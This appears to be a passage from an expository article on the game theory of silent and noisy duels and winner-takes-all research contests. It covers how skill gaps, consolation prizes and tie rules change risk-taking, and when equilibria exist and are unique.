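Which player takes more risk depends on how risk is measured. On a common scale of difficulty, the stronger player takes slightly more. But the same task is riskier for a weaker player, so measured by each player's own chance of success, the weaker player mostly takes more. The stronger player has a 58.5% chance of succeeding at their median task, while the weaker player has only about a 36% chance at theirs. Anyone who compared the two researchers' failure rates would conclude that the less skilled one was bolder, even though that researcher had chosen slightly easier projects.

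Gross and Bergstrom's point about stronger competition also needs a qualification, because a stronger opponent leads a weak player to try both harder and safer tasks. When a weak player faces a strong one, about 44% of the weak player's attempts are at tasks harder than any that two weak players would try against each other. About 12% are at safe tasks, with p above 0.9, compared with 7% between two weak players. The weak player's average chance of success does fall, from 50% to 45%.

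### Larger gaps, and gaps in other places

When the weaker player has the point mass, the comparison that gave the limit of 1/3 for equal players also gives a short formula for the stronger player's share. Write s for the stronger player's overall chance of success. Certainty and the hardest task in the range must be worth the same to the weaker player, so

1 − s = Q(a) + (1 − Q(a))(1 − s)/2,

which gives s = (1 − Q(a))/(1 + Q(a)). As shown above, s is also the stronger player's share of the prize. The stronger player's advantage therefore depends only on how likely the weaker player is to succeed at the hardest task that either of them tries. If that chance is 1/3, the players are even.

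| Weaker player's chance when the stronger has p | Hardest task tried (p) | Weaker player's chance there | Weaker player's point mass | Stronger player's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 50% |
| p² | 0.481 | 0.231 | 0.073 | 62% |
| p³ | 0.568 | 0.183 | 0.124 | 69% |
| p⁵ | 0.669 | 0.134 | 0.192 | 76% |
| p¹⁰ | 0.782 | 0.085 | 0.283 | 84% |

The stronger player's advantage grows slowly. In the last row, the weaker player fails 999 times in 1,000 at a task that the stronger player manages half the time, yet still gets 16% of the prize. This depends on the assumption that each player, however unskilled, has some task at which they can't fail. The stronger player therefore has to keep succeeding at harder tasks.

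Either player can be the one who sometimes chooses certainty, although it is the weaker player in every unequal contest in the table. Suppose the weaker player matches the stronger one on every task up to p = 1/2, then stays at about 1/2 until the very easiest tasks and catches up only at the end. The same conditions then give a common start of 0.366 and a point mass of about 0.155 for the stronger player, who gets about 54% of the prize. So the weaker player sometimes chooses certainty when their disadvantage is greatest, in relative terms, at hard tasks, as it is with p², but may never do so if they keep up on the hard tasks and fall behind on the easier ones.

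### What Karlin and Dresher solved

Gross and Bergstrom credit the unequal-skill solution to the books by Karlin and Dresher and draw their curves from it. RAND's mathematicians had been working on general accuracy functions for a decade before those books appeared. Blackwell wrote a memorandum on the silent duel with arbitrary accuracy in 1948, and Girshick generalised it a year later. Restrepo's 1957 solution for players with many shots also contains the unequal-skill result. In Kun's account of that solution, the density with one shot each is proportional to Q′/(Q²P), as derived above.

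Karlin's 1959 volume treats the silent duel as part of a much larger class of games. Teraoka (1981), in *Silent-Noisy Duel with Uncertain Existence of the Shot*, restates the lemma that covers this class. The main conditions are that each player does better by waiting as long as the order of the shots stays the same, and that at the last moment it is better to shoot just before the opponent than just after. Each player then has exactly one optimal strategy. Both strategies have densities over the same range from a to 1, and at most one of them has a point mass at 1. Karlin's proof uses integral equations. Ha also reproduces Karlin's classification of the possible solutions, which includes games where players sometimes act at the first moment. That never happens in the ordinary silent duel, because a shot at the first moment can't hit.

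Dresher wrote for a broader audience. RAND describes *Games of Strategy* as an introduction to game theory and its military, economic and political applications. According to Teraoka, both books also solve a duel in which the players are equally accurate but only one has a silencer, so only that player can hear the other's shot.

Teraoka's formulas can be used to compare the advantage of having the only silencer with an advantage in skill. When accuracy rises linearly, neither player fires before their success probability p reaches √6 − 2, or about 0.449, and the player with the silencer has an expected score of 5 − 2√6, or about 0.101. That is 55% of the prize. Having the only silencer therefore raises a player's share above an even split by less than half as much as having a success probability of p against an opponent's p². Only the player with the noisy gun sometimes waits until success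 is certain.

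## How do we know that an equilibrium exists and is the only one?

For the duels solved so far, checking every reply proves that an equilibrium exists. But we can do this check only after finding the right strategies, and it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the players take different risks. Proving existence and uniqueness for a whole class of duels takes more general theorems, and the standard theorem for finite games doesn't apply.

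### Why the theorem for finite games is not enough

Von Neumann's theorem applies when players choose from a finite list. A natural way to extend it is to restrict the duelists to a grid of success probabilities, such as whole percentages, find the equilibrium, and then make the grid finer and finer. This works if payoffs change continuously with the players' choices. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe credit Jean Ville with proving in 1938 that zero-sum games with continuous payoffs on an interval have equilibria (*All Games Have Equilibria*, 2026).

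The duel's payoff is not continuous. Against an opponent who chooses 0.7, a player's expected payoff is about 0.49 just below that level, 0 at that level and about −0.49 just above it. On every grid, one player might choose the level one step below the other's. As the steps shrink, the two choices approach the same level, so the players tie in the limit even though one of them had the advantage on every grid. The limit of the grid strategies therefore need not be an equilibrium of the continuous game.

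### A game where no equilibrium exists

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 in which this problem is fatal. Khan and colleagues describe it as a battle between two commanders. Each divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. The second commander also has half a unit stationed permanently at the second battlefield. If the commanders send x and y to the first battlefield, the first commander's payoff, after a constant is added, is:

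- −1 if y is greater than x but less than x + 1/2
- 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2
- +1 otherwise

The first commander can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by choosing x = 0 with probability 1/3 and x = 1 with probability 2/3, and no strategy guarantees more. Let A be the probability that the first commander chooses an x below 1/2. A second commander who knows the strategy can choose y just under 1/2, above practically all of those choices, which leaves the first with about 1 − 2A. Choosing y = 1 instead leaves the first with at most A. Whatever A is, at least one of these two amounts is no more than about 1/3.

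Ha calculates that the second commander can hold the first to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Again, the second commander cannot do better. A first commander who knows the second's strategy can reply with 0, a number just under 1/2, or 1. With weights of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, these replies average at least about 3/7 against any strategy, so at least one of them must yield that much.

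So the first commander can't secure more than 1/3, and the second can't hold the first below 3/7. The game has no value and therefore no equilibrium. This happens because both commanders want to choose a number just under 1/2, the one who gets closer wins, and no number below 1/2 is the closest to it.

Solving a game on a grid doesn't prove that the original game has an equilibrium. Khan and colleagues find that the first commander's equilibrium payoff is 2/5 if both use the same grid, and 1/3 if the second's grid comes closer to 1/2. The same calculation gives 3/7 if the first's grid comes closer. But in the silent duel, who has the finer grid hardly matters, because a player can round each draw from the equilibrium density to a nearby grid point and, if the grid is fine enough, still guarantee almost half the prize against any opponent.

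Some games without an equilibrium gain one if we change what counts as a strategy. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use *finitely additive* probabilities, which let a player put probability on "just under 1/2" without putting it on any particular number. Karlin claimed a similar result for two-player zero-sum games in 1950, but his proof assumed that the order of averaging over the two players' choices makes no difference, and with these probabilities it can matter. The silent duel has an equilibrium in ordinary probabilities, so we don't need finitely additive ones here.

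### Karlin's conditions

Yanovskaya, in *Game involving the choice of the moment of time*, states that two-player zero-sum games of timing have a value and optimal strategies when the payoff jumps only where the players' choices coincide and otherwise rises as a player waits. Karlin's method finds those strategies. It applies to payoff kernels with one formula, L(p, q), when the first player's attempt is riskier and another, M(p, q), when it is safer. Ha lists the conditions:

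- L and M are smooth, including at the edge where p = q.
- Both rise with the first player's p and fall with the second player's q, except that the slope may vanish when both are 1.
- At the two ends of the range, the payoff for a tie lies between L and M.

In the classical duel, L = p − q + pq and M = p − q − pq. L increases with p at the rate 1 + q, and M at the rate 1 − q. The rate for M is 0 when q = 1, but M then applies only at p = 1. Likewise, both payoffs decrease as q rises, with the corresponding exception for L at p = 1. A tie scores 0, which lies between L = 1 and M = −1 when p = q = 1. When p = q = 0, all three payoffs are 0.

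Sion and Wolfe's game fails the smoothness condition because its L jumps where y = x + 1/2. The condition on ties matters too. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) gives an example in which one player receives 1 if somebody acts alone and 0 if both act together, and the reward shrinks with delay. That player can get as close to 1 as they like by acting at a random moment in a very short opening interval, but can't get exactly 1. The game has a value but no equilibrium. Its shrinking reward also breaks the condition on waiting.

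### From indifference to an integral equation

Karlin looks for strategies with a density from a to 1 and possible point masses at the lowest available choice and at 1. When L exceeds M at certainty, as in the duel, the problem is to find a and the densities.

Start with the case where the first player uses only a density f. The second player must do equally well at every level q in the range, so

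∫ₐ^q L(p, q) f(p) dp + ∫_q^1 M(p, q) f(p) dp = v.

Differentiating with respect to q removes the unknown value v. Writing L_q and M_q for the slopes of L and M in q, we get

(L(q, q) − M(q, q)) f(q) = −∫ₐ^q L_q(p, q) f(p) dp − ∫_q^1 M_q(p, q) f(p) dp.

The left side is the second player's loss from moving to a slightly safer attempt and falling behind the first player's attempts near q. The right side is the gain from succeeding more often. In the classical duel, the equation becomes

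2q² f(q) = ∫ₐ^q (1 − p) f(p) dp + ∫_q^1 (1 + p) f(p) dp.

The factor 1 − p appears because an extra success helps against a riskier attempt only if that attempt fails. Against a safer attempt, an extra success always wins, and it also prevents the win that the first player would otherwise get with probability p.

This is an *integral equation*, because the unknown density appears inside the integrals. Dividing by 2q² turns the right side into an *operator*, Tₐ, which takes any density of attempts and returns the density needed at each level to cancel the opponent's gain from waiting. An equilibrium density must equal the density that Tₐ returns, so Tₐf = f.

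### How the eigenvalue fixes the starting point

For most values of a, no density satisfies this equation. Tₐ may return the same shape multiplied by a constant λ, called an *eigenvalue* of the operator, and the equation holds only if λ = 1.

Because waiting always improves the opponent's accuracy, Tₐ turns any density into one that is positive throughout the range. For operators like this, only the largest eigenvalue has a solution that is never negative. A probability density can't be negative, so only that eigenvalue matters. Ha reports that it falls continuously as the starting point a rises, and approaches 0 as a approaches 1. At most one starting point can therefore make it equal to 1. One exists whenever L exceeds M at certainty and the two are equal at some lower level. In the duel they are equal at p = 0.

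For the classical duel, we can calculate the eigenvalue at any starting point. Solving Tₐf = λf gives densities proportional to 1/p^(2+s), where s = 1/λ, and putting these back into the equation gives

1 + 2s = (s/a − 1 − s)/aˢ.

| Start of range, a | Largest eigenvalue, λ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.10 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |

If the range started at 0.2, attempts would have to be 2.1 times as dense as they are to stop the opponent from waiting. If it started at 0.5, fewer than half of the attempts would be needed, and the opponent would do better to take more risk. At 1/3, the incentives to wait and to take more risk balance. The density is proportional to 1/p³, and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives the familiar 1/(4p³).

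The condition that M falls as q rises ensures that the second player can't gain by choosing q outside the range. If q is below a, the second player always makes the riskier attempt, so the first player's score is an average of M. That score rises as q falls, so the second player does worse by going lower.

Unequal players have one operator each, and their largest eigenvalues may reach 1 at different starting points. In the earlier example with success probabilities p and p², these are the starting points found above, 0.481 and 0.455. At the common start of 0.481, the weaker player's operator has a largest eigenvalue of about 0.86. The point mass at certainty makes up the difference, because it gives the opponent an extra reason to wait and raises the density required.

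When the solution has no simple formula, it can be written as a series. The first term is the density that balances the point mass, and each later term balances the attempts added by the term before it. Because the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the terms eventually shrink and the series converges.

### Why there is only one solution

Karlin's uniqueness result covers every kernel that meets his conditions. For the classical duel, a short argument is enough.

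Suppose another strategy also guarantees a player an expected score of at least 0. Against an opponent who uses the density 1/(4p³), it must score exactly 0, because no strategy can score more against that density. So it can't use levels below 1/3, which score less than 0 against the density. It must also score exactly 0 against essentially every level between 1/3 and 1, because scoring more over some interval would make its average score against the density positive.

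The new strategy therefore satisfies the same indifference condition as the old one. Let m be its overall chance of success and S(p) its chance of succeeding at level p or a riskier one. The condition from the equal-skill derivation gives

S(p) = (1 + m)/2 − m/(2p).

At p = 1/3, S(p) equals 1/2 − m. A probability can't be negative, so m is at most 1/2. As p approaches 1, S(p) approaches 1/2, and since S(p) can't exceed m, m is at least 1/2. So m is exactly 1/2, and neither end has a point mass. This gives S(p) = 3/4 − 1/(4p), as before, so the new strategy has the same density as the old one.

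This also rules out equilibria in which equally skilled players behave differently, because each player's strategy must guarantee the value and only one strategy does.

Max Shiffman studied symmetric games of timing at RAND before Karlin's book appeared. The uniqueness result in RAND's *On Games of Timing* also covers symmetric games with a point mass at 0, which matters when players can already hit at the start. In Ha's solution for a duel that opens with an accuracy of 0.4, each player fires immediately with probability 0.625. Otherwise, the player waits until accuracy reaches 0.5 and then fires with the usual density 1/(4p³).

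### Existence beyond constant-sum games

Karlin's method requires one player's gain to be the other's loss, which is not the case if nobody gets the prize when both fail. Dasgupta and Maskin (1982; journal version 1986), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games*, gave existence conditions that cover many such games. As Khan and colleagues summarise them, the conditions concern where payoffs jump, what happens to their total, and what a player can do about a jump.

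The jumps must be confined to a thin set of outcomes. In the duel they occur only on the line p = q in the square of all possible pairs.

The players' total payoff must not drop suddenly where their individual payoffs jump. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, explains that competitive games often satisfy this condition because a player whose payoff jumps up has usually taken something from another, whose payoff jumps down. In the duel, a slight undercut moves the prize from one successful player to the other. If nobody gets the prize when both players fail, the total payoff is the chance that at least one succeeds, p + q − pq, which doesn't jump.

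Finally, a player at a jump must be able to do about as well by shifting their own choice slightly. In the duel, a player who might tie can do this by undercutting.

These conditions guarantee an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but they don't give a formula for it. Reny describes a later test, due to Paulo Monteiro and Frank Page, that is easier to apply. As before, the total payoff must not drop suddenly. Each choice must also have a replacement that does almost as well against every opposing choice, even if the opponent then changes that choice slightly. In the duel, a slightly lower p works as the replacement because it loses almost nothing against distant choices and gains against nearby ones.

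Sion and Wolfe's game fails this test even though its total payoff is constant. The first commander's choice of 0 ties with 1/2 and beats 1. The tie becomes a loss if the second commander moves just below 1/2. The first commander could avoid that loss by choosing a number well above 1/2, but then wouldn't beat 1, so no single replacement keeps both results.

With three players, a timing game may lack even an approximate equilibrium. Laraki and colleagues describe a game in which, whatever the players do, at least one of them can gain more than some fixed amount by switching strategies. The payoffs in that game always add up to 0, so a constant total alone does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium.

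The existence of an equilibrium is better established for the silent contest with many players. Gross and Bergstrom show in an appendix that Dasgupta and Maskin's results apply to this contest for any number of scientists, as long as there are fewer prizes than scientists and unclaimed prizes are not awarded. It therefore has an equilibrium in which all the scientists use the same strategy, and that strategy has no point masses.

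### Which games have a unique equilibrium

The uniqueness results cover fewer cases than the existence results. When the payoffs don't add up to a constant, a player's equilibrium strategy need not guarantee a value, so the uniqueness argument for the classical duel doesn't work.

With two equally skilled players and no award after a joint failure, a different argument rules out a second equilibrium. As in the unequal-skill duel, both players' ranges must start at the same level a, with no point mass there. An attempt at a wins whenever it succeeds, so each player's expected winnings are a. Indifference then gives both players the same density, and any remaining probability must be a point mass at certainty. This point mass would have to be the same for both players, but, as before, they can't both have one. So neither does, and only one value of a is possible.

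| Game | Why an equilibrium exists | What is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal players, coin toss after joint failure | Direct check of every reply | The equilibrium |
| Two unequal players, coin toss after joint failure | Karlin's method | The equilibrium, under Karlin's conditions |
| Two equal players, no award after joint failure | Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions | The equilibrium |
| More players or prizes, unclaimed prizes unawarded | Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions | Neither these conditions nor Karlin's theorem settles it |

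In the last row, Gross and Bergstrom look only for equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Their method gives the amount of risk the scientists take in such an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out equilibria in which equally skilled scientists use different strategies.

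## How does the rule for joint failure change the risk taken?

The more the players receive after a joint failure, the more risk they take. If two equally skilled players toss a coin for the prize after a joint failure, they both fail in 25% of contests. If the organiser keeps the prize instead, they both fail in 17%.

### A sure success or a gamble

Suppose each player chooses between a safe project, which always succeeds, and a gamble, which succeeds with probability p. A successful gamble beats the safe project, and if both players succeed at the same option, they draw lots for the prize. Gross and Bergstrom work out this game in an appendix for the case where nobody gets the prize if both players fail. The table gives a player's expected winnings when p = 0.55.

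| Player's choice | Opponent's choice | No award | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | 0.399 | 0.500 |
| Safe | Gamble | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The rule changes only the first row, because both players can fail only if both gamble. If a coin toss decides a joint failure, two gamblers each win half the time, whatever p is. Against a gambler, gambling earns 1/2 and the safe project earns 1 − p. Against a safe opponent, gambling earns p and the safe project earns 1/2. So both players gamble whenever p is above 1/2.

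With no award, a gamble against another gambler earns p − p²/2. This exceeds the 1 − p from playing safe only when p is above 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Between 1/2 and 0.586, the best reply to a gambler is to play safe, and the best reply to a safe player is to gamble. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player therefore mixes, choosing the safe project with probability

(p² − 4p + 2)/(1 − p)².

At p = 0.55, this is about 0.51. Each player's expected winnings are then 0.475, and both fail in about 5% of contests, compared with 20% under the coin toss.

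The two-option game also has equilibria in which one player always gambles and the other always plays safe. At p = 0.55, the gambler gets 0.55 and the safe player gets 0.45. These equilibria disappear when players can choose any success probability, because a player facing a safe opponent could beat the safe project with an attempt that succeeds 99% of the time instead of accepting a 45% chance of failure.

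A consolation prize above 1/2 makes gambling more attractive when the other player also gambles, because the consolation prize is paid only if both fail. Suppose each player gets 3/4 of a prize after a joint failure, so that the organiser pays out more than when somebody wins. At p = 0.45, gambling against a gambler earns 0.576, while playing safe earns 0.55. Against a safe opponent, playing safe is still better, by 0.50 to 0.45. Both players gambling and both playing safe are therefore equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they gamble.

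### The solution for any consolation prize

When the players can choose any success probability, Alpern and Howard solve the contest for any number of players and every consolation prize c with 0 ≤ c < 1. The two-player case needs only a small change to the argument for the classical duel.

Let φ be the chance that a player fails overall, and let S(p) again be the chance that the opponent succeeds with an attempt riskier than p. A success at level p wins with probability 1 − S(p). A failure earns c if the opponent also fails, so it is worth cφ on average. If v is a player's expected winnings in equilibrium, every level in the range must satisfy

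p(1 − S(p)) + (1 − p)cφ = v.

At p = 1 the player never fails and wins exactly when the opponent fails, so v = φ. Putting this in and solving for S(p) gives

S(p) = 1 − cφ − (1 − c)φ/p.

The slope of S(p) is p f(p), as before, so the density is

f(p) = (1 − c)φ/p³.

This density has the same 1/p³ shape as the classical duel's. The consolation prize affects only where the range starts and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

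To find φ, we can count the organiser's payments. The players together expect 2φ. The organiser pays 1 if anyone succeeds and 2c if both fail, so

2φ = 1 − φ² + 2cφ².

The solution between 0 and 1 is

φ = 1/(1 + √(2(1 − c))).

The range starts at the level a where S(a) = 0, which gives a = (1 − c)φ/(1 − cφ). As in the classical duel, a player gains nothing by going lower.

| Consolation prize c | Start of range | Mean success probability | Chance of joint failure | Expected winnings of each player |
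|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.172 | 0.414 |
| 1/4 | 0.380 | 0.551 | 0.202 | 0.449 |
| 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.261 | 0.414 | 0.343 | 0.586 |
| 0.9 | 0.183 | 0.309 | 0.477 | 0.691 |

The row for c = 1/2 is the classical duel. Researchers studied the game in the row for c = 0 separately, as a *marksmanship contest*, in which each player shoots at a target instead of at the other player. Kurisu (1980), in *On a Three-Person Silent Marksmanship Contest*, credits Minoru Sakaguchi with solving the two-player version a few years earlier. Alpern and Howard report that Henig and O'Neill proved the equilibrium unique in *Games of Boldness, Where the Player Performing the Hardest Task Wins* (1992). They think both papers overlooked a solution that Ernst Presman and Isaac Sonin had published in Russian in 1977.

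### Why a reward for failing leads to more failures

A consolation prize reduces how much a player loses by failing. With no award, a player at the risky end of the range loses a whole prize by failing, because a success there is sure to win. With the coin toss, a failure is worth 1/4 of a prize, so the player loses only 3/4. When c = 3/4, the loss is about 0.56.

Suppose two players are using the equilibrium strategy for the rule that nobody wins if both fail, and the organiser then announces that a coin toss will settle joint failures. If the opponent doesn't react, they still fail 41.4% of the time, so a player who fails now has a 0.207 chance of winning. Under the old rule, every attempt in the range had a 0.414 chance of winning. A certain success still has that chance, because it never leads to a coin toss. The riskiest attempt in the range succeeds with probability 0.414 and fails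 with probability 0.586, so its chance of winning rises to 0.414 + 0.586 × 0.207, or about 0.535. The player should therefore switch to the riskiest attempt.

The opponent has the same incentive, and each player's extra failures make the other's failures more valuable. The value of a failure rises from 0.207 to 0.25 at the new equilibrium. The players stop taking more risk because attempts become concentrated at the risky end, where a success is then more likely to lose to an even riskier one. With no award, the riskiest attempts are 14 times as common as those near certainty. The ratio is 27 with the coin toss and 56 with a consolation prize of 3/4.

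Alpern and Howard (2017), in *Winner-Takes-All Games*, reach the same failure rates by another route. They treat each player as first deciding how often to fail, then distributing the successes over the levels as well as possible. For a player who already fails as often as the opponent, failing slightly more often has a net cost of

1 + φ/2 − 1/(2φ)

per extra failure, before any consolation prize. The last term is there because a player who accepts more failures can succeed at harder tasks. The consolation prize returns cφ per extra failure, and in equilibrium the two amounts are equal. With c = 0, the players increase their failure rate until the net cost rises to zero, at φ = 0.414. A positive c pays them to go further.

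### What an organiser gets for the money

Alpern and Howard suggest that the designer of a research tournament could vary the consolation prize. Whether a designer should offer one depends on what the tournament is for. In the next table, which follows from the densities above, a task is hard if p is 0.5 or less and very hard if p is 0.3 or less.

| Consolation prize c | Chance of any success | Chance of success at a hard task | Chance of success at a very hard task | Organiser's expected payment |
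|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.38 |

A firm that needs any working solution does best, among these rules, to pay nothing for failure, because it gets a solution more often and pays less. A firm that has no use for an easy solution may do better to share the prize when everyone fails, since this raises the chance of success at a hard task from 31% to 44%. Going beyond 3/4 lowers that chance again, because the players attempt harder tasks but fail too often.

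These figures are for a given prize and number of entrants. They hold only if the organiser can tell an honest failure from no attempt at all, which matters more as c rises. If c is above 1/2, both players would do better by agreeing to fail. With c = 3/4, each would earn 0.75 if both failed deliberately, compared with 0.586 in equilibrium. But they couldn't rely on the agreement, because either could break it with an attempt that was sure to succeed and take the whole prize.

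At c = 1 that temptation disappears, because a joint failure pays each player as much as a win. The formula then gives φ = 1, so neither player ever succeeds. This is like a real duel between two people who care only about staying alive. Each values surviving together as much as being the only survivor, and both are sure to survive if they fire immediately, when they are certain to miss. If they value joint survival slightly less than victory, c is just below 1, and they fire early and usually miss.

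### A penalty, and a player who keeps the prize

The same method solves two rules that Alpern and Howard's theorem leaves out. The results below are calculations from the indifference equations.

Suppose first that each player loses 1 after a joint failure, so c = −1. This might happen if both work for a company that closes unless one of them succeeds. The formula gives a failure rate of 1/3, a range starting at 1/2 and a density of 2/(3p³). Both players fail in only one contest in nine, and each player's expected payoff is 1/3.

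Even a penalty as large as the prize doesn't make the players choose certainty. If one did, the other could take a very small risk and win almost every time. A player who fails now wants the rival to succeed, because losing the contest has a payoff of 0 and a joint failure has a payoff of −1. Larger penalties move the range only slowly towards certainty. With c = −7, the range starts at 2/3 and both players still fail in 4% of contests.

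Under the second rule, one designated player, the holder, keeps the prize if both fail, as a champion might keep a title that no challenger has won. The other player is the challenger. The two are equally skilled, and their payoffs again add up to 1.

The challenger gets nothing after a joint failure, so an attempt at level p earns p times the chance that the holder has no riskier success. This must be the same throughout the range. At the start of the range it equals a, so the challenger's expected winnings are a, and the holder's density must be a/p³. The holder has no point mass, and setting the total probability to 1 gives

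a² + 2a − 1 = 0,

so a = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The holder therefore gets the prize 58.6% of the time.

Now let φ be the challenger's failure rate. For the holder, a success at the start of the range always wins and a failure is worth φ, so

a + (1 − a)φ = 1 − a.

This gives φ ≈ 0.293. The challenger's density must also keep the holder indifferent at every higher level, so the density is 0.293/p³. It accounts for 70.7% of the probability, and the remaining 29.3% is a point mass at p = 1.

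| | Holder | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Start of range | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Density | 0.414/p³ | 0.293/p³ |
| Point mass at certainty | 0 | 0.293 |
| Chance of success | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| Share of the prize | 0.586 | 0.414 |

The holder uses exactly the same strategy as a player in a contest with no award, even though the holder benefits from a joint failure. This is because each player's strategy in equilibrium has to keep the opponent indifferent, and the challenger gets nothing after a joint failure. The holder's advantage instead affects the challenger, who often plays safe because only a certain success guarantees that the holder doesn't keep the prize by default.

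The holder wins outright in about 46% of contests and keeps the prize after a joint failure in another 12%. Under the coin toss, 25% of contests end in joint failure. The total payment after a joint failure is the same under both rules, but both players take less risk when one of them receives all of it, so the rule's effect depends on who receives the money as well as on the amount.

### Does the rule matter when skills differ?

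Gross and Bergstrom state that unequal skill has the same qualitative effect under either rule. We can test this by solving their example, p against p², with no award if both players fail.

Saito and Dohi give the general densities for unequal players in a contest that may stop at a random moment. If the contest never stops early, their formulas give 2a²/p⁴ for the stronger player and a/p⁴ for the weaker, where a is the common start on the stronger player's scale. As in the classical duel, the player whose own density would start at the easier task has no point mass. Here that is the stronger player. Setting the total probability of their density to 1 gives

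2a³ + 3a − 2 = 0,

so a ≈ 0.554. The weaker player's density then accounts for 90.3% of the probability, leaving a point mass of about 0.097 at certainty. With a coin toss, the point mass was 0.073.

The next table compares the two rules for each pairing, measuring every task by the strong player's chance of success.

| Contest | Player | Start, coin toss | Start, no award | Median, coin toss | Median, no award |
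|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong players | Either | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.447 | 0.541 |
| One of each | Stronger | 0.481 | 0.554 | 0.585 | 0.662 |
| One of each | Weaker | 0.481 | 0.554 | 0.598 | 0.680 |
| Two weak players | Either | 0.577 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.736 |

Removing the award makes every player in the table more cautious, but the stronger player still chooses slightly harder tasks than the weaker one, and easier tasks than two strong players would choose against each other. So Gross and Bergstrom's statement holds for their example, and it also holds when the skill gap is larger. If the weaker player succeeds with probability p³, the point mass rises from 0.124 with the coin toss to 0.163 with no award. For p¹⁰, it rises from 0.283 to 0.364.

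The statement doesn't hold for every kind of skill gap. In the earlier example, the weaker player matches the stronger one on tasks up to p = 1/2, then stays at about 1/2 until the very easiest tasks. If a coin toss decides the winner when both fail, about 54% of the stronger player's attempts are at tasks with p below 1/2, compared with 46% of the weaker player's, and the stronger player wins about 54% of the time. If there is no award when both fail, the range starts at 1/2. The stronger player then attempts only the very easiest tasks, where success is almost certain, while the weaker player's attempts are spread over the whole range and succeed about half the time. Each player gets about half the prize despite the difference in skill.

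If no prize is awarded when both players fail, each player's expected winnings equal their own chance of success at the hardest task in the range. In this example, the two players are equally good at that task, so being better at easier tasks helps the stronger player avoid failure but doesn't raise their winnings above the weaker player's. If a coin toss decides the winner when both fail, the stronger player's advantage at easier tasks still helps, because failing less often gives the opponent fewer chances to win the toss.

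### Why the rule for equal successes does not matter

Both players can also succeed at the same level, and published versions of the contest treat this tie differently. Alpern and Howard split the prize, while Kurisu gives both players nothing. Presman and Sonin (2006), in *The existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium point in an m-player game*, hold a lottery whose rules may vary with the time of the shots. Garnaev (2000), in *Games of Timing*, allows any payoff for firing at the same moment that is lower than the payoff for firing first.

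All these rules lead to the same equilibrium, because the two players in the contests above never both put a point mass on the same level. Alpern and Howard's 2017 paper states the general result that the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect either player's chance of winning if at least one player's scores have no point mass. For three equally skilled players and no award, Kurisu finds expected winnings of 0.2831 each. Alpern and Howard's formula gives the same number, even though their players share the prize after a tie.

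The rule must leave players a reason to undercut each other. Suppose that joint failure earns no award and that two players who succeed at the same level each receive a full prize. If both choose a 0.7 chance of success, each expects 0.7 of a prize. A player who goes lower is less likely to succeed and wins nothing extra, and one who goes higher expects at most 0.3. So 0.7 is an equilibrium, as is every other shared choice from 1/2 to 1. Saito and Dohi report that Teraoka's version of the contest, which gives full credit for simultaneous shots, has countless equilibria, while a version with reduced credit has only one. If players earn a bonus for acting together, both may settle on the same fixed moment.

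In theory, any reduction in the credit for a tie brings back the random equilibrium. If each player got 99% of a prize after a tie, both could choose certainty and receive 0.99. But either could then raise their expected winnings to 0.999 by choosing a success probability of 0.999. The only equilibrium is still the random one, in which each player expects 0.414. Real players might well ignore a gain of 0.009 and keep choosing certainty, so the theory's prediction is least convincing when a tie is worth almost as much as a win. When the players split a single prize, the gain from choosing slightly less than certainty is much larger, at almost half the prize.

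## When is a fixed choice enough?

Players in the silent duel randomise because an opponent who expects a fixed choice can take slightly more risk and win whenever both succeed. A fixed choice is safe if it guarantees at least the value of the game. It can still be safe in variants where players hear each other's misses, have only a few risk levels to choose from, are barred from very risky attempts, or can spread one attempt over time.

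### Hearing the other player miss

In the noisy duel, a player who hears a miss can wait until success is certain and then win. A player who fires first at success probability p therefore wins with probability p and loses otherwise. That player's expected score is 2p − 1. If the opponent fires first at success probability q, the player's expected score is 1 − 2q.

For equally skilled players, these scores are equal at 1/2. Each player would rather let the other fire first before that point, but would rather fire first after it. So both plan to fire at 1/2, or to wait until they are certain to hit if they hear the other miss earlier. Against this plan, an opponent who fires at 0.4 has an expected score of −0.2, and one who waits past 1/2 breaks even.

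A fixed choice doesn't work in the silent duel because firing just before the opponent is worth 2p² more than firing just after, at almost the same p, and this difference is positive at every level above 0. In the noisy duel the difference is 4p − 2, which is 0 at p = 1/2, so neither player gains by firing slightly earlier at that level.

With unequal players, Ha shows that both should wait until their success probabilities add up to 1. The stronger player then doesn't mind who fires first. In the earlier example, with success probabilities p and p², the condition is

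p + p² = 1,

which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The weaker player's chance is then about 0.382. The stronger player's expected score is √5 − 2, or about 0.236, whoever fires first and even if both fire together.

The value of the silent duel with the same skills is about 0.248, so silencers raise the stronger player's share of the prize only from 61.8% to 62.4%. The effect is similar for larger skill gaps of this kind. If the weaker player succeeds with probability p¹⁰, the share rises from 83.5% to 84.3%.

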